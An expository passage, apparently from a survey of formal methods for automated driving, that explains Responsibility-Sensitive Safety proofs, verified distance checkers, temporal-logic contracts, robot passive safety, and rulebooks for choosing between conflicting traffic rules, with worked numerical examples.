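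The invariant is that either the gap is safe or the ego is carrying out a response that began when the gap was safe. The gap may therefore be too short for a while without invalidating the proof. A car that suddenly cuts in breaks this invariant, because the gap is already too short when the response begins. RSS has a separate rule against cutting in recklessly.

When several cars are nearby, each proper response sets a maximum for the ego car's acceleration, and obeying the lowest maximum satisfies them all. The proof can therefore treat the other cars one at a time. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues warn that this would fail if a car also had to speed up when another approached fast from behind, because the minimum acceleration set by the car behind could exceed the maximum set by the car ahead.

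If everyone complies, there are no collisions. For this to hold, each driver must give the guarantees that others rely on. Hasuo therefore asks for two proofs of every RSS rule. One shows that the ego vehicle is safe if the others behave responsibly, and the other shows that the ego vehicle's response is responsible. The second proof remains informal, because principles such as "Right of way is given, not taken" have not yet been written as formulas.

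### A machine-checked distance checker

RSS assumes that the front car may brake harder than the rear car has to. If the ego brakes harder than the car ahead, the simple formula can fail, as an earlier example showed. Rizaldi (2019), in *Formal specification, monitoring, and verification of autonomous vehicles in Isabelle/HOL*, covers this situation too by distinguishing five cases:

| Where the ego would stop, ignoring the other car | Result |
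|---|---|
| Before the point where the front car started braking | No collision |
| At or beyond the point where the front car stops | Collision |
| In between, but it has caught up by the end of its reaction time | Collision |
| In between, and before the front car's position at the end of the reaction time | No collision |
| In between, and at or beyond that position | Depends on speeds and braking rates |

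The last case is the difficult one. Suppose the ego drives at 30 m/s, reacts after one second and brakes at 10 m/s². The front car brakes from 25 m/s at 5 m/s². Comparing stopping points gives a safe distance of 30 + 45 − 62.5 = 12.5 m. But if the gap is 15 m, the cars collide. After one second the gap is 7.5 m and the ego is 10 m/s faster. It brakes 5 m/s² harder than the front car from then on, so it needs another 10²/(2·5) = 10 m to match the front car's speed. The correct safe distance is 17.5 m:

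$$\frac{(20-30)^2}{2\cdot5}+(30-25)\cdot1+\tfrac12\cdot5\cdot1^2=17.5.$$

Rizaldi proves in Isabelle that the checker is sound (every gap it accepts avoids a collision) and complete (it accepts every gap that avoids a collision). Both results hold for straight-line driving with constant braking rates.

Parts of this proof were automatic, but the search for the formula was not. A general procedure for real arithmetic can derive the formula in principle, but the problem's eight variables appeared to be too many for the version in the proof checker HOL Light, so the researchers found the cases by hand.

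Loos and colleagues had already verified a cruise controller under the assumption that all vehicles brake equally well, but they used the simple distance formula without proving it. Rizaldi's proof confirms that the formula is correct under that assumption.

A computer cannot store most real numbers exactly, and rounding could make an unsafe gap appear safe. A second version of the checker therefore replaces every number with an interval that contains it, and accepts a gap only if it is safe for all values in the intervals. This version is still sound, but no longer complete, because it may reject a gap that is only just long enough.

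### Proofs for whole manoeuvres

The original RSS rules require a car to keep a safe distance, but they do not ensure that it reaches its destination. *Formal Modelling of Safety Architecture for Responsibility-Aware Autonomous Vehicle via Event-B Refinement* (2024) describes a car that has to stop at a given place on the hard shoulder. The car could follow the rules perfectly and still miss the place, for instance by braking behind other cars until it is too late to change lanes.

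*Goal-Aware RSS for Complex Scenarios via Program Logic* (2022) extends RSS to such goals. It treats a manoeuvre as a program that contains differential equations for the car's movement, and introduces a logic called dFHL for proving statements about such programs. The name refers to Floyd–Hoare logic, a classic method for proving software correct. As *Formal Verification of Safety Architectures for Automated Driving* (2023) explains, a statement in dFHL has four parts:

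$$\{A\}\ \alpha\ \{B\}:S.$$

If A is true when the manoeuvre α begins, then α ends with B true, and S is true throughout. For an RSS rule, A is the condition on the gap, α is the proper response, B is the goal and S is the absence of collisions.

Proofs of short manoeuvres combine into proofs of longer ones. If α leads from A to B and β leads from B to C, then doing α and then β leads from A to C, and S is true throughout if it is true during both. The researchers use this to work backwards from the goal. In a simplified version of the example, the car drives at 20 m/s in the lane furthest from the hard shoulder, each lane change takes four seconds, and braking is at 4 m/s²:

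1. To stop at the right place, the car must be on the hard shoulder at least 20²/(2·4) = 50 m before it.
2. The last lane change takes 80 m, so the car must begin it at least 130 m before the place.
3. The lane change before that takes another 80 m, so the car must begin it at least 210 m before the place.

The full condition also includes the necessary gaps to other cars in each lane. At 180 m the car can still drive safely, but the proof no longer guarantees that it will reach the goal. In experiments, goal-aware RSS was effective at both avoiding collisions and reaching the goal.

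### Contracts between vehicles

A contract is a rule that every vehicle must keep so that others can rely on it. Arechiga (2019), in *Specifying Safety of Autonomous Vehicles in Signal Temporal Logic*, develops a set of STL contracts that prevent collisions if every vehicle complies. Preliminary evidence suggests that the contracts are no more restrictive than existing guidelines for human drivers.

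An advantage of STL is that the formula used in the proof can also check recorded drives. For instance, one can write the central duty in RSS as

$$\square\big(H_{[0,\rho]}(d_{\min}-\text{gap}>0)\Rightarrow(\text{braking}-b_{\min}\ge0\ \vee\ \text{speed}=0)\big).$$

If the gap has been too short throughout the last ρ seconds, the ego must be braking at b_min or more, or standing still.

Contracts can also divide responsibility between the vehicles and a central coordinator. In *Correct by Design Coordination of Autonomous Driving Systems* (Bozga and Sifakis, 2022), the coordinator regularly assigns each vehicle a stretch of free road. Each vehicle's contract is to stay within its stretch, provided it could do so at the start. The coordinator's contract is to assign new stretches that do not overlap, provided the old ones did not overlap and the vehicles kept to them. Together, the two contracts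 form an invariant that rules out collisions.

The vehicle's contract does much of the work that A2 leaves to the distance controller in MLSL, and Bozga and Sifakis show how to choose speeds that satisfy it. Suppose a car has 100 m of free road, drives at 20 m/s and can brake at 5 m/s². It chooses its speed v for one second from now. The distance it covers until then, plus its braking distance afterwards, must fit into the free road:

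$$\frac{20+v}{2}+\frac{v^2}{2\cdot5}\le100.$$

The car may therefore accelerate to at most 27.6 m/s, if its engine allows it. The method requires every vehicle to obey the coordinator, so it suits a port or a warehouse better than a public road.

### Robots among people

A robot in a corridor cannot guarantee that it will never collide, because there are no lanes and people can walk towards it from any side. Mitsch, Quesel and Platzer, in *From Safety to Guilty & from Liveness to Niceness*, discuss two weaker properties that a robot can guarantee. Passive safety means that the robot is standing still whenever a collision happens. Passive friendly safety also requires it to leave others enough room to stop.

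Researchers use differential dynamic logic to prove that agents who follow the rules do not collide. This logic describes a robot as a program that combines decisions with differential equations. The formula [α]φ means that φ is true after every possible run of the program α. The theorem prover KeYmaera helps construct proofs in this logic.

A robot moving in a straight line towards a person shows how such a proof works. Let d be the distance between them and v the robot's speed. The person approaches at speed V, the robot brakes at rate b, and it makes a new decision at least every T seconds. One round of the program is

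$$\begin{aligned}&\big(a:=-b\ \cup\ (?v=0;\ a:=0)\ \cup\ (?\text{far};\ a:=A)\big);\ t:=0;\\&\{d'=-v-V,\ v'=a,\ t'=1\ \&\ v\ge0\wedge t\le T\}.\end{aligned}$$

The symbol ∪ marks a choice, and a question mark introduces a test that the robot must pass before taking that option. The robot may always brake, may stay where it is if it has stopped, and may accelerate at rate A only if the person is far enough away. The second line describes how distance and speed change until the next decision.

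Passive safety is the formula [α*](d ≤ 0 ⇒ v = 0), where α* means any number of rounds. A suitable invariant is

$$v=0\ \vee\ d\ge\frac{v^2}{2b}+\frac{V\,v}{b}.$$

The robot covers v²/(2b) while braking. This takes v/b seconds, during which the person walks V v/b. While the robot brakes, both sides of the inequality shrink at the same rate, v + V, so the inequality stays true. For acceleration, "far" must also include everything that can happen before the next decision:

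$$d\ge\frac{v^2}{2b}+\frac{V\,v}{b}+\Big(\frac Ab+1\Big)\Big(\frac{A\,T^2}{2}+T(v+V)\Big).$$

Suppose a robot is moving at 1 m/s, can brake at 2 m/s² and accelerate at 1 m/s², and makes a decision every tenth of a second. If a person is walking at 1.5 m/s, the robot may accelerate only if the person is at least 1.38 m away. The proof applies to every speed and distance, not just these.

Mitsch and colleagues verified the dynamic window algorithm against both safety properties. In this widely used method, a robot chooses among the speeds and turns it can reach in the next moment. To show why passive safety is not enough, they give the example of a robot that moves quickly into the path of a train and stops right in front of it. Passive friendly safety adds the distance the other agent needs to stop. In the corridor, a person who takes half a second to react and slows down at 1.5 m/s² needs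 another 0.75 m to react and 0.75 m to brake, or 1.5 m in total.

Both properties also ignore direction, so the robot stops even for someone approaching from behind, which can make it harder for that person to get around it. Making each agent responsible only for the area in front of it would avoid this, but two agents that both turn suddenly could then collide without either being to blame. Fault may not be clear from the moment of collision alone. If one car hits another from behind, the driver behind may have fallen asleep or the driver in front may have cut in, so a rule that assigns blame has to refer to what happened before the collision.

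Progress is harder to guarantee than safety. A person can block a robot's path forever, and two robots can have incompatible goals, such as when one has to stay in a place that the other has to reach. Mitsch and colleagues suggest giving each robot its own area, or letting robots enter each other's areas for a limited time.

### When others break the rules or sensors err

All these proofs depend on assumptions about other agents and perception, and real traffic violates both. Hasuo considers it unrealistic to expect RSS to eliminate accidents, because human drivers will not always follow its principles. The proof still helps establish liability, since a collision means that someone broke a rule or an assumption was wrong.

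One response is to assume less. Passive safety assumes only a limit on how fast people move, not that they follow rules. RSS also leaves some margin, because its formula assumes that the ego brakes comfortably. In the example with 87.1 m, the ego reaches 30.6 m/s and then needs 117 m to stop at 4 m/s², but only 58.5 m if it can brake at 8 m/s². Suppose the car ahead brakes at 9 m/s² instead of the assumed 8 m/s² and so stops 4.3 m earlier. The ego would then hit it when braking comfortably, but could avoid the collision by braking harder. One RSS principle requires drivers to avoid a crash whenever they can do so without causing another.

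The calculation can include sensor errors with known limits. Rizaldi's interval checker takes a range for each measured value, and its soundness proof covers all values in that range. In the running example, the safe distance is 57.5 m and the measured gap is 60 m. If the gap may be wrong by 0.5 m and each speed by 0.1 m/s, the ego needs at most 58.7 m and has at least 59.5 m, so the checker accepts the gap. If the speeds may be wrong by 0.3 m/s, the ego may need 61.1 m, so the checker rejects it.

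Another response is to monitor the rules during the drive. Hekmatnejad, Yaghoubi and colleagues (2019), in *Encoding and Monitoring Responsibility Sensitive Safety Rules for Automated Vehicles*, wrote the RSS rules in STL and checked them on traffic scenarios from CommonRoad, a public collection. Monitoring was efficient even in heavy traffic, and violations were infrequent with the parameters they chose. A monitor can also intervene, as in a simplex architecture. There, a complex planner drives the car, and the monitor switches to a simple, verified controller while that controller can still take over safely, so the planner itself needs no proof. Eberhart, Dubut and colleagues (2023), in *Formal Verification of Automated Driving*, extend dFHL with proof rules for such architectures, so that the proof also covers the switch.

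None of this helps if the sensors miss a car, because a monitor that uses the same sensors will miss it too. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues therefore want at least two independent systems to detect every object. If each system makes a dangerous error in one of 30,000 hours, both do so in the same hour only about once in a billion hours. It is feasible to test each system for 30,000 hours, but the calculation is valid only if their errors are independent. Fog that blocks both a camera and a laser scanner would make joint failures far more common.

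## Choosing between rules that cannot all be kept

The collision proofs assume that each agent can do what its rules require. Sometimes no available action keeps every rule. Suppose a delivery van has stopped in the ego's lane, beside a solid line, and will stay there for another 90 seconds. The oncoming lane is empty. The ego must not be held up for more than 30 seconds, must leave at least 1 m to any vehicle it passes, and must not cross the line. It has three options:

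| Option | Delay beyond 30 s | Missing clearance | Time across the line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait behind the van | 60 s | 0 | 0 |
| Squeeze past within the lane | 0 | 0.4 m | 0 |
| Cross the line | 0 | 0 | 4 s |

The conjunction of the three rules is false for every option, so a planner cannot use it to choose among them. A safety filter with incompatible barrier conditions has the same problem. Robustness gives each option a number, but the choice again depends on the units. Squeezing past scores highest when clearance is measured in metres, and crossing the line scores highest when it is measured in centimetres.

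### Four remedies

A rule writer can resolve the conflict in several ways:

| Remedy | Example | Resulting choice |
|---|---|---|
| Add an exception | The ego may cross the line to pass a stopped vehicle if the oncoming lane is free. | Cross |
| Rank the rules | Delay matters most, then clearance, then the line. | Cross |
| Weight the rules | Each second of delay costs 1 point, each missing metre 50, and each second across the line 10. | Squeeze past |
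| Change a threshold | The ego may be held up for 90 seconds. | Wait |

An exception to a rule is easy to explain to a court. The survey by Manas and colleagues describes a system with a base rule against crossing a solid line and an exception for carefully passing a stalled vehicle. A monitor can then distinguish a justified crossing from an ordinary violation. But a van whose driver is delivering a parcel has not stalled, so this exception would not allow the ego vehicle to cross the line to pass it. Halder and colleagues consider it cumbersome, and often intractable, to list every combination of rules that might conflict. Twelve rules form 66 pairs and 4,083 combinations of two or more.

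Changing a threshold also affects situations unrelated to the conflict. Reducing the required clearance to 0.6 m would let the ego vehicle pass the van, but would also let it pass every cyclist at that distance.

### Rulebooks

Ranking requires a way to measure and compare violations. In *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks*, Censi, Slutsky and colleagues (2019) describe the method they used for self-driving cars at nuTonomy. A rule is a function that gives each possible outcome a score of zero or more, where zero means full compliance. An outcome includes the movements of all agents. No outcome counts as infeasible, because the car has to do something even when every option is bad.

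The score determines what the car does once it has to break a rule. If a speed-limit rule gives 1 for any speeding and 0 otherwise, a car that must briefly exceed the limit can then keep speeding without worsening its score. Censi and colleagues therefore suggest measuring the time spent above the limit, perhaps multiplied by the largest excess. For unavoidable collisions with people, they suggest measuring the kinetic energy transferred to human bodies.

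A rulebook is a set of such rules with an order of priority. One rule may rank above another, two may have equal rank, or their relative priority may be left open. Outcome x is at least as good as outcome y if, for every rule that x violates more, x violates some higher-ranked rule less:

$$x\lesssim y\iff \forall r:\ r(x)>r(y)\Rightarrow\exists r'>r:\ r'(x)<r'(y).$$

Suppose the delay rule ranks above the other two, which are not ranked against each other. Compared with waiting, crossing the line does worse on the line rule but better on the higher-ranked delay rule, so crossing is preferable. Squeezing past is preferable to waiting for the same reason. Neither crossing nor squeezing past is preferable to the other, because each does worse on one rule and doesn't make up for it on a higher-ranked one.

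Censi and colleagues use almost the same scene, with a wider detour as a fourth option and path length as the lowest-ranked rule. The tighter crossing beats the detour because it is shorter and does equally well on the other rules. To choose between crossing and squeezing past, someone has to rank the clearance and lane-keeping rules. In tests with nuTonomy's planner, the car crossed the lane boundary when clearance ranked higher and stayed in its lane when lane keeping ranked higher.

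Developers can refine a rulebook in three ways without reversing any strict preference it already expresses. They can rank two rules whose relative priority was undecided, combine rules of equal rank into one score, or add a new rule below all the others. A rule added higher up can reverse existing preferences.

*Risk-Aware Rulebooks for Multi-Objective Trajectory Evaluation under Uncertainty* (Wongpiromsarn, 2026) and *Risk-Aware Optimal Control with Rulebooks* (2026) describe weighted sums as rulebooks in which all rules have equal rank. However, equal rank alone does not supply the weights; a developer introduces them when combining the rules' scores. Under the definition above, two outcomes remain incomparable if each is better on one of two equally ranked rules.

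### When ranks and weights disagree

If every rule has its own rank, the comparison is lexicographic, like the order of words in a dictionary. With delay first, clearance second and the line third, the options have these scores:

$$\text{wait}=(60,0,0),\qquad \text{squeeze}=(0,0.4,0),\qquad \text{cross}=(0,0,4).$$

Waiting is ruled out first because it causes the most delay. Clearance is compared next, and squeezing past leaves too little, so the ego crosses the line. If clearance came first, the line second and delay last, the ego would wait, however long the van stayed.

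The weights in the table of remedies give penalties of 60 points for waiting, 50 × 0.4 = 20 for squeezing past and 10 × 4 = 40 for crossing. The ego now squeezes past, although a missing metre is penalised five times as heavily as a second across the line. In a narrower lane, with 0.9 m of clearance missing, the penalty for squeezing past would be 45 points and the ego would cross. Raising the weight for clearance to 200 would also make the ego cross in the original scene, but it would still squeeze past if only 0.1 m were missing. No finite weight makes clearance take priority in every scene, because the missing distance can be arbitrarily small.

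A weighted sum can also exclude sensible compromises. Suppose three plans violate two rules by (0, 10), (6, 6) and (10, 0). Neither of the other plans beats the middle one on both rules, yet the middle plan never has the lowest weighted sum, whatever positive weights are used. With equal weights of 1, for example, it scores 12 and the others score 10.

Strict ranking has the opposite fault, because the smallest difference on a higher-ranked rule outweighs any difference on a lower-ranked one. If passing without crossing the line would leave the ego vehicle a millimetre short of the required clearance, it would cross the line. Halder and colleagues give the example of the scores (3.005, 100) and (3.006, 2). The first is preferred because its score on the first rule is 0.001 lower, although it violates the second rule fifty times as much.

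### Turning a ranking into one number

Halder and colleagues solve this problem by sorting violations into levels. Their planner takes over when ordinary planning cannot find a trajectory that satisfies every STL formula. It assigns each violation a level based on its negative robustness, with level 0 for full compliance. Two violations at the same level count as equal, so the planner can use lower-ranked rules to choose between them.

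In their example, a car approaches a broken-down vehicle. Avoiding collisions ranks first, making progress second and staying in the lane third. Collisions have levels 0 and 1, progress has levels 0 to 6, and lane keeping has levels 0 to 3. The levels therefore need one, three and two binary digits. Writing these digits one after another produces a single cost:

$$s=32\,c_{\text{collision}}+4\,c_{\text{progress}}+c_{\text{lane}}.$$

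| Trajectory | Levels | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Passes and returns to the lane | (0, 1, 1) | 5 |
| Passes but does not fully return | (0, 1, 2) | 6 |
| Gets furthest but does not return | (0, 1, 3) | 7 |
| Stays in the lane and makes little progress | (0, 5, 0) | 20 |
| Collides | (1, 4, 0) | 48 |

This weighted sum always agrees with the ranking of the levels. The worst lane violation adds 3 to the sum, less than one level of progress violation adds, and the worst progress and lane violations together add 27, less than a collision adds. Such weights exist because each rule has only finitely many levels.

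To find a low-cost plan, the planner samples many random variations of a plan, shifts the plan towards those with lower costs, and repeats this with smaller variations. In 10,000 small test problems with known solutions, the average cost was 0.26% above the optimum, compared with 4.13% for an earlier version of the solver. A plan with a cost this close to the optimum may still substantially violate low-ranked rules, because they contribute little to the total.

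Halder and colleagues ranked 12 specifications for realistic traffic. Respecting physical limits and avoiding collisions came first, making way for ambulances came next, and keeping to the schedule came last. With the levels they chose, the penalty for violations has 52 binary digits. At one simulated intersection, the ego vehicle moved aside for an ambulance, returned to its lane, then braked hard when an impatient driver cut in front of it.

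They also compared their method on 1,750 CommonRoad scenarios with the usual approach, which optimises the highest-ranked rule, fixes the result as a constraint, and then moves on to the next rule. The usual approach found no solution in 51.3% of the scenarios, partly because they implemented it with the same sampling solver and discarded every sample that missed an earlier optimum. Where both methods found a solution, the quality was nearly identical, but the usual approach took 4.9 seconds on average and theirs took 0.38 seconds.

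Halder and colleagues compared their planner with five other solvers using the same objective function. It did at least as well in 74.2% to 93.1% of scenarios, depending on the solver. The strongest competitor, Frenetix, found a better plan about a quarter of the time. Halder and colleagues' planner is not yet fast enough for the intersection test, where the car needs a new plan every 0.2 seconds. They want a safety operator or a verification program to approve each plan that breaks rules, and the car to perform a fail-safe manoeuvre if the plan is not approved.

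*Real-Time Rulebook-Aware Nonlinear MPC for Autonomous Driving with Priority-Biased Tiered Slacks* (2026) aims at real-time control and evaluates drives against 25 ranked rules. Its rules on turn signals and lane selection are placeholders that no drive can violate, so full compliance with them is uninformative.

### Relaxing the rules as little as possible

A fixed ranking of rules cannot adapt to the situation, so Wu and Lyu (2026) do not use one in *Feasibility Restoration under Conflicting STL Specifications with Pareto-Optimal Refinement*. They cite reports of robotaxis blocking ambulances in San Francisco in 2023 and in Austin in 2026 as examples of what can happen when a car stops because it cannot resolve a conflict between rules.

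Their method divides the STL formulas into non-negotiable and negotiable ones. Each negotiable formula φ gets an allowance δ_φ, and the planner looks for the smallest total allowance that makes a plan possible:

$$\min\sum_\varphi\delta_\varphi\quad\text{subject to}\quad \rho_\varphi\ge-\delta_\varphi,\quad \delta_\varphi\ge0.$$

The non-negotiable formulas must still have a robustness of at least zero. This step is a weighted sum with every weight equal to one. In the van example, with violations measured as in the table, it would select squeezing past, which has the smallest total, 0.4.

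Different plans may need the same total allowance but have very different consequences. A refinement step therefore permits a slightly larger total and compares the risk to each road user. This risk is the probability of a collision multiplied by its severity and by the person's or vehicle's vulnerability. One plan dominates another if it is no worse on any risk and better on at least one. Plans that no other plan dominates are Pareto-optimal. The program finds them by minimising one risk while capping the others at various values, then discarding all dominated plans. A rulebook with no priorities would compare plans in the same way.

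Keeping the risks separate matters here because Wu and Lyu's severity formula depends on mass. They assume 70 kg for a pedestrian, 1,500 kg for the ego vehicle and 5,000 kg for an ambulance. At the same collision probability and relative speed, the calculated risk to the ambulance is almost six times the risk to the pedestrian, even though they treat the pedestrian as three times as vulnerable. A planner that added the two risks together would give priority to the ambulance.

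They tested the method in two simulated scenes:

- **Pedestrian and ambulance.** The ego is about to cross an intersection with an ambulance close behind when a pedestrian steps out. Staying on the drivable surface is non-negotiable. Reaching the other side and keeping 2 m from the pedestrian and the ambulance are negotiable. The selected plan turns gradually left while slowing down smoothly.
- **Runaway car.** The ego is waiting at a red light when an out-of-control car approaches from behind. With the smallest possible relaxation, the ego moves only slightly into the emergency lane. After refinement, it accelerates and moves further in, breaking the lane rule more but getting out of the way sooner.

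Wu and Lyu compare plotted trajectories but give no success rates or computing times. Their main baseline is their own method without refinement. Several plans are usually Pareto-optimal, and their program selects the one closest to what an ordinary controller would have done. This avoids a fixed ranking of the rules, but closeness to the ordinary controller does not justify putting one person at greater risk than another.

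### Specific rules that override general ones

Lawyers often resolve conflicts between rules by letting a specific rule override a general one. Defeasible logic similarly combines rules about what normally follows with a separate list of which rule takes precedence when two lead to opposite conclusions.

Bhuiyan, Governatori and colleagues (2023), in *Driving Decision Making of Autonomous Vehicle According to Queensland Overtaking Traffic Rules*, apply this to vehicles that display a "do not overtake turning vehicle" sign. Drivers must not pass such a vehicle on the right while it is signalling and turning right, unless it is safe to do so. In simplified form, with F for "forbidden" and P for "permitted", the rules are

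$$\begin{aligned}r_1:&\ \text{sign}\wedge\text{turning right}\wedge\text{signalling}\rightsquigarrow F(\text{pass right}),\\ r_2:&\ \text{sign}\wedge\text{turning right}\wedge\text{signalling}\wedge\text{safe}\rightsquigarrow P(\text{pass right}),\end{aligned}$$

with r₂ overriding r₁. If passing is safe, both rules apply and r₂ wins. If the car cannot establish whether passing is safe, only r₁ applies, so passing remains forbidden. Had the rule writer put "not safe" into the trigger of r₁ instead, the car would first have to prove that passing was unsafe before the ban applied.

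In a rulebook, a car that crosses a solid line to pass an obstacle still violates the line rule, and it scores better if it returns quickly. In defeasible logic, however, a permission to cross defeats the ban, so there is no violation to minimise. The permission therefore needs its own limits, such as requiring the car to return to its lane once it has passed the obstacle.

Bhuiyan and colleagues compared their system's verdicts on simulated overtaking manoeuvres with those of drivers and specialists. The verdicts agreed in about 85% of clear cases and 59% of borderline ones. The researchers had expected about 50% agreement on the borderline cases because people find them hard to judge. Chan, Li and colleagues, in *Formalise Regulations for Autonomous Vehicles with Right-Open Temporal Deontic Defeasible Logic*, add time to such rules and distinguish the person responsible for an event from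 whoever carries it out.

Some obligations become impossible to meet even though no other rule overrides them. *A Deontic Logic Analysis of Autonomous Systems' Safety* (2020) considers the RSS rule against hitting someone from behind, which a controller cannot satisfy once a collision is unavoidable. It therefore proposes a weaker duty not to bring about a collision deliberately. A controller can still meet this duty when a collision is unavoidable, but the duty does not require the car to brake before the impact, whereas a rule that scores the energy of the collision does.

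### Who sets the order

Existing law sets few priorities between rules. UN Regulation 157 requires an automated lane keeping system to obey local traffic rules, but does not specify which rule should give way when they conflict. Westhofen and colleagues (in Borges et al.) found that only about 1% of the German motorway rules they examined define priorities. Becker analysed charts based on Regulation 157 and also found that priorities between normal and emergency driving were missing. Courts can excuse a violation that prevented greater harm, but only after the event, and a planner needs the rules ranked before it acts.

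Censi and colleagues argue that national or global regulation should set the priorities that concern safety and liability after public debate, rather than leaving them to engineers. The only priority they regard as settled is that human safety comes first. Their production system had about 15 rules, and they estimated that fully covering Massachusetts or Singapore would take about 200, in roughly a dozen priority groups. *Structured AI and Rulebooks*, published by nuTonomy's parent company Aptiv, also calls for a common set of prioritised principles. It offers the rules defined by Aptiv's team as a guide for regulators, which would give one manufacturer considerable influence over the standard.

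One of Censi and colleagues' experiments shows why the order of the rules needs public scrutiny. In the planner's estimate of the scene, two vehicles had suddenly appeared about 12 m ahead, one in each lane. The ego vehicle was travelling at 9.5 m/s and could brake at only 3.5 m/s², so a collision was unavoidable. When all collisions counted equally, the ego vehicle swerved into the opposite lane, where it had more distance to slow down before the impact. When collisions for which it would be at fault ranked higher, it stayed in its lane and hit the wrong-way vehicle at a higher speed, because it would not be at fault for that collision.

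Fixed legal priorities would make cars from different manufacturers more predictable, and investigators could check a car's decision against a published order. But the right order may depend on the situation, which is a reason to leave some rules unranked. *ScenicRules* (2026), a benchmark for automated driving, changes the priority of whole groups of rules between scenarios and proposes learning priorities from data. Wongpiromsarn notes that people also disagree about the best way to drive. Even if the law leaves two rules unranked, the manufacturer's software still has to choose between them when they conflict.

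Regulators could publish a partial rulebook and let manufacturers refine it, since the permitted refinements cannot reverse the regulators' strict preferences. They would have to fix the tolerances as well as the order. In an example by Wongpiromsarn, a car travelling at 15 m/s approaches pedestrians on the pavement 25 m ahead. Avoiding collisions ranks first and lane keeping second, with traffic flow and comfort below them:

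| Action | Probability of a collision | Other violations |
|---|---|---|
| Keep going | 0.1% | None |
| Slow down gently | 1% | Slightly impedes traffic |
| Brake to a stop | 0 | Impedes traffic, uncomfortable |
| Move 1 m out of the lane | 0 | Lane keeping |

Slowing down gently makes a collision more likely because some pedestrians take it as an invitation to cross. The order of the rules is the same in each of the following cases, but the car's choice changes with their tolerances. If the collision rule allows a probability of 0.1%, the car keeps going. If it allows less, the car moves over when the lane rule allows a deviation of 1 m, and otherwise brakes to a stop.
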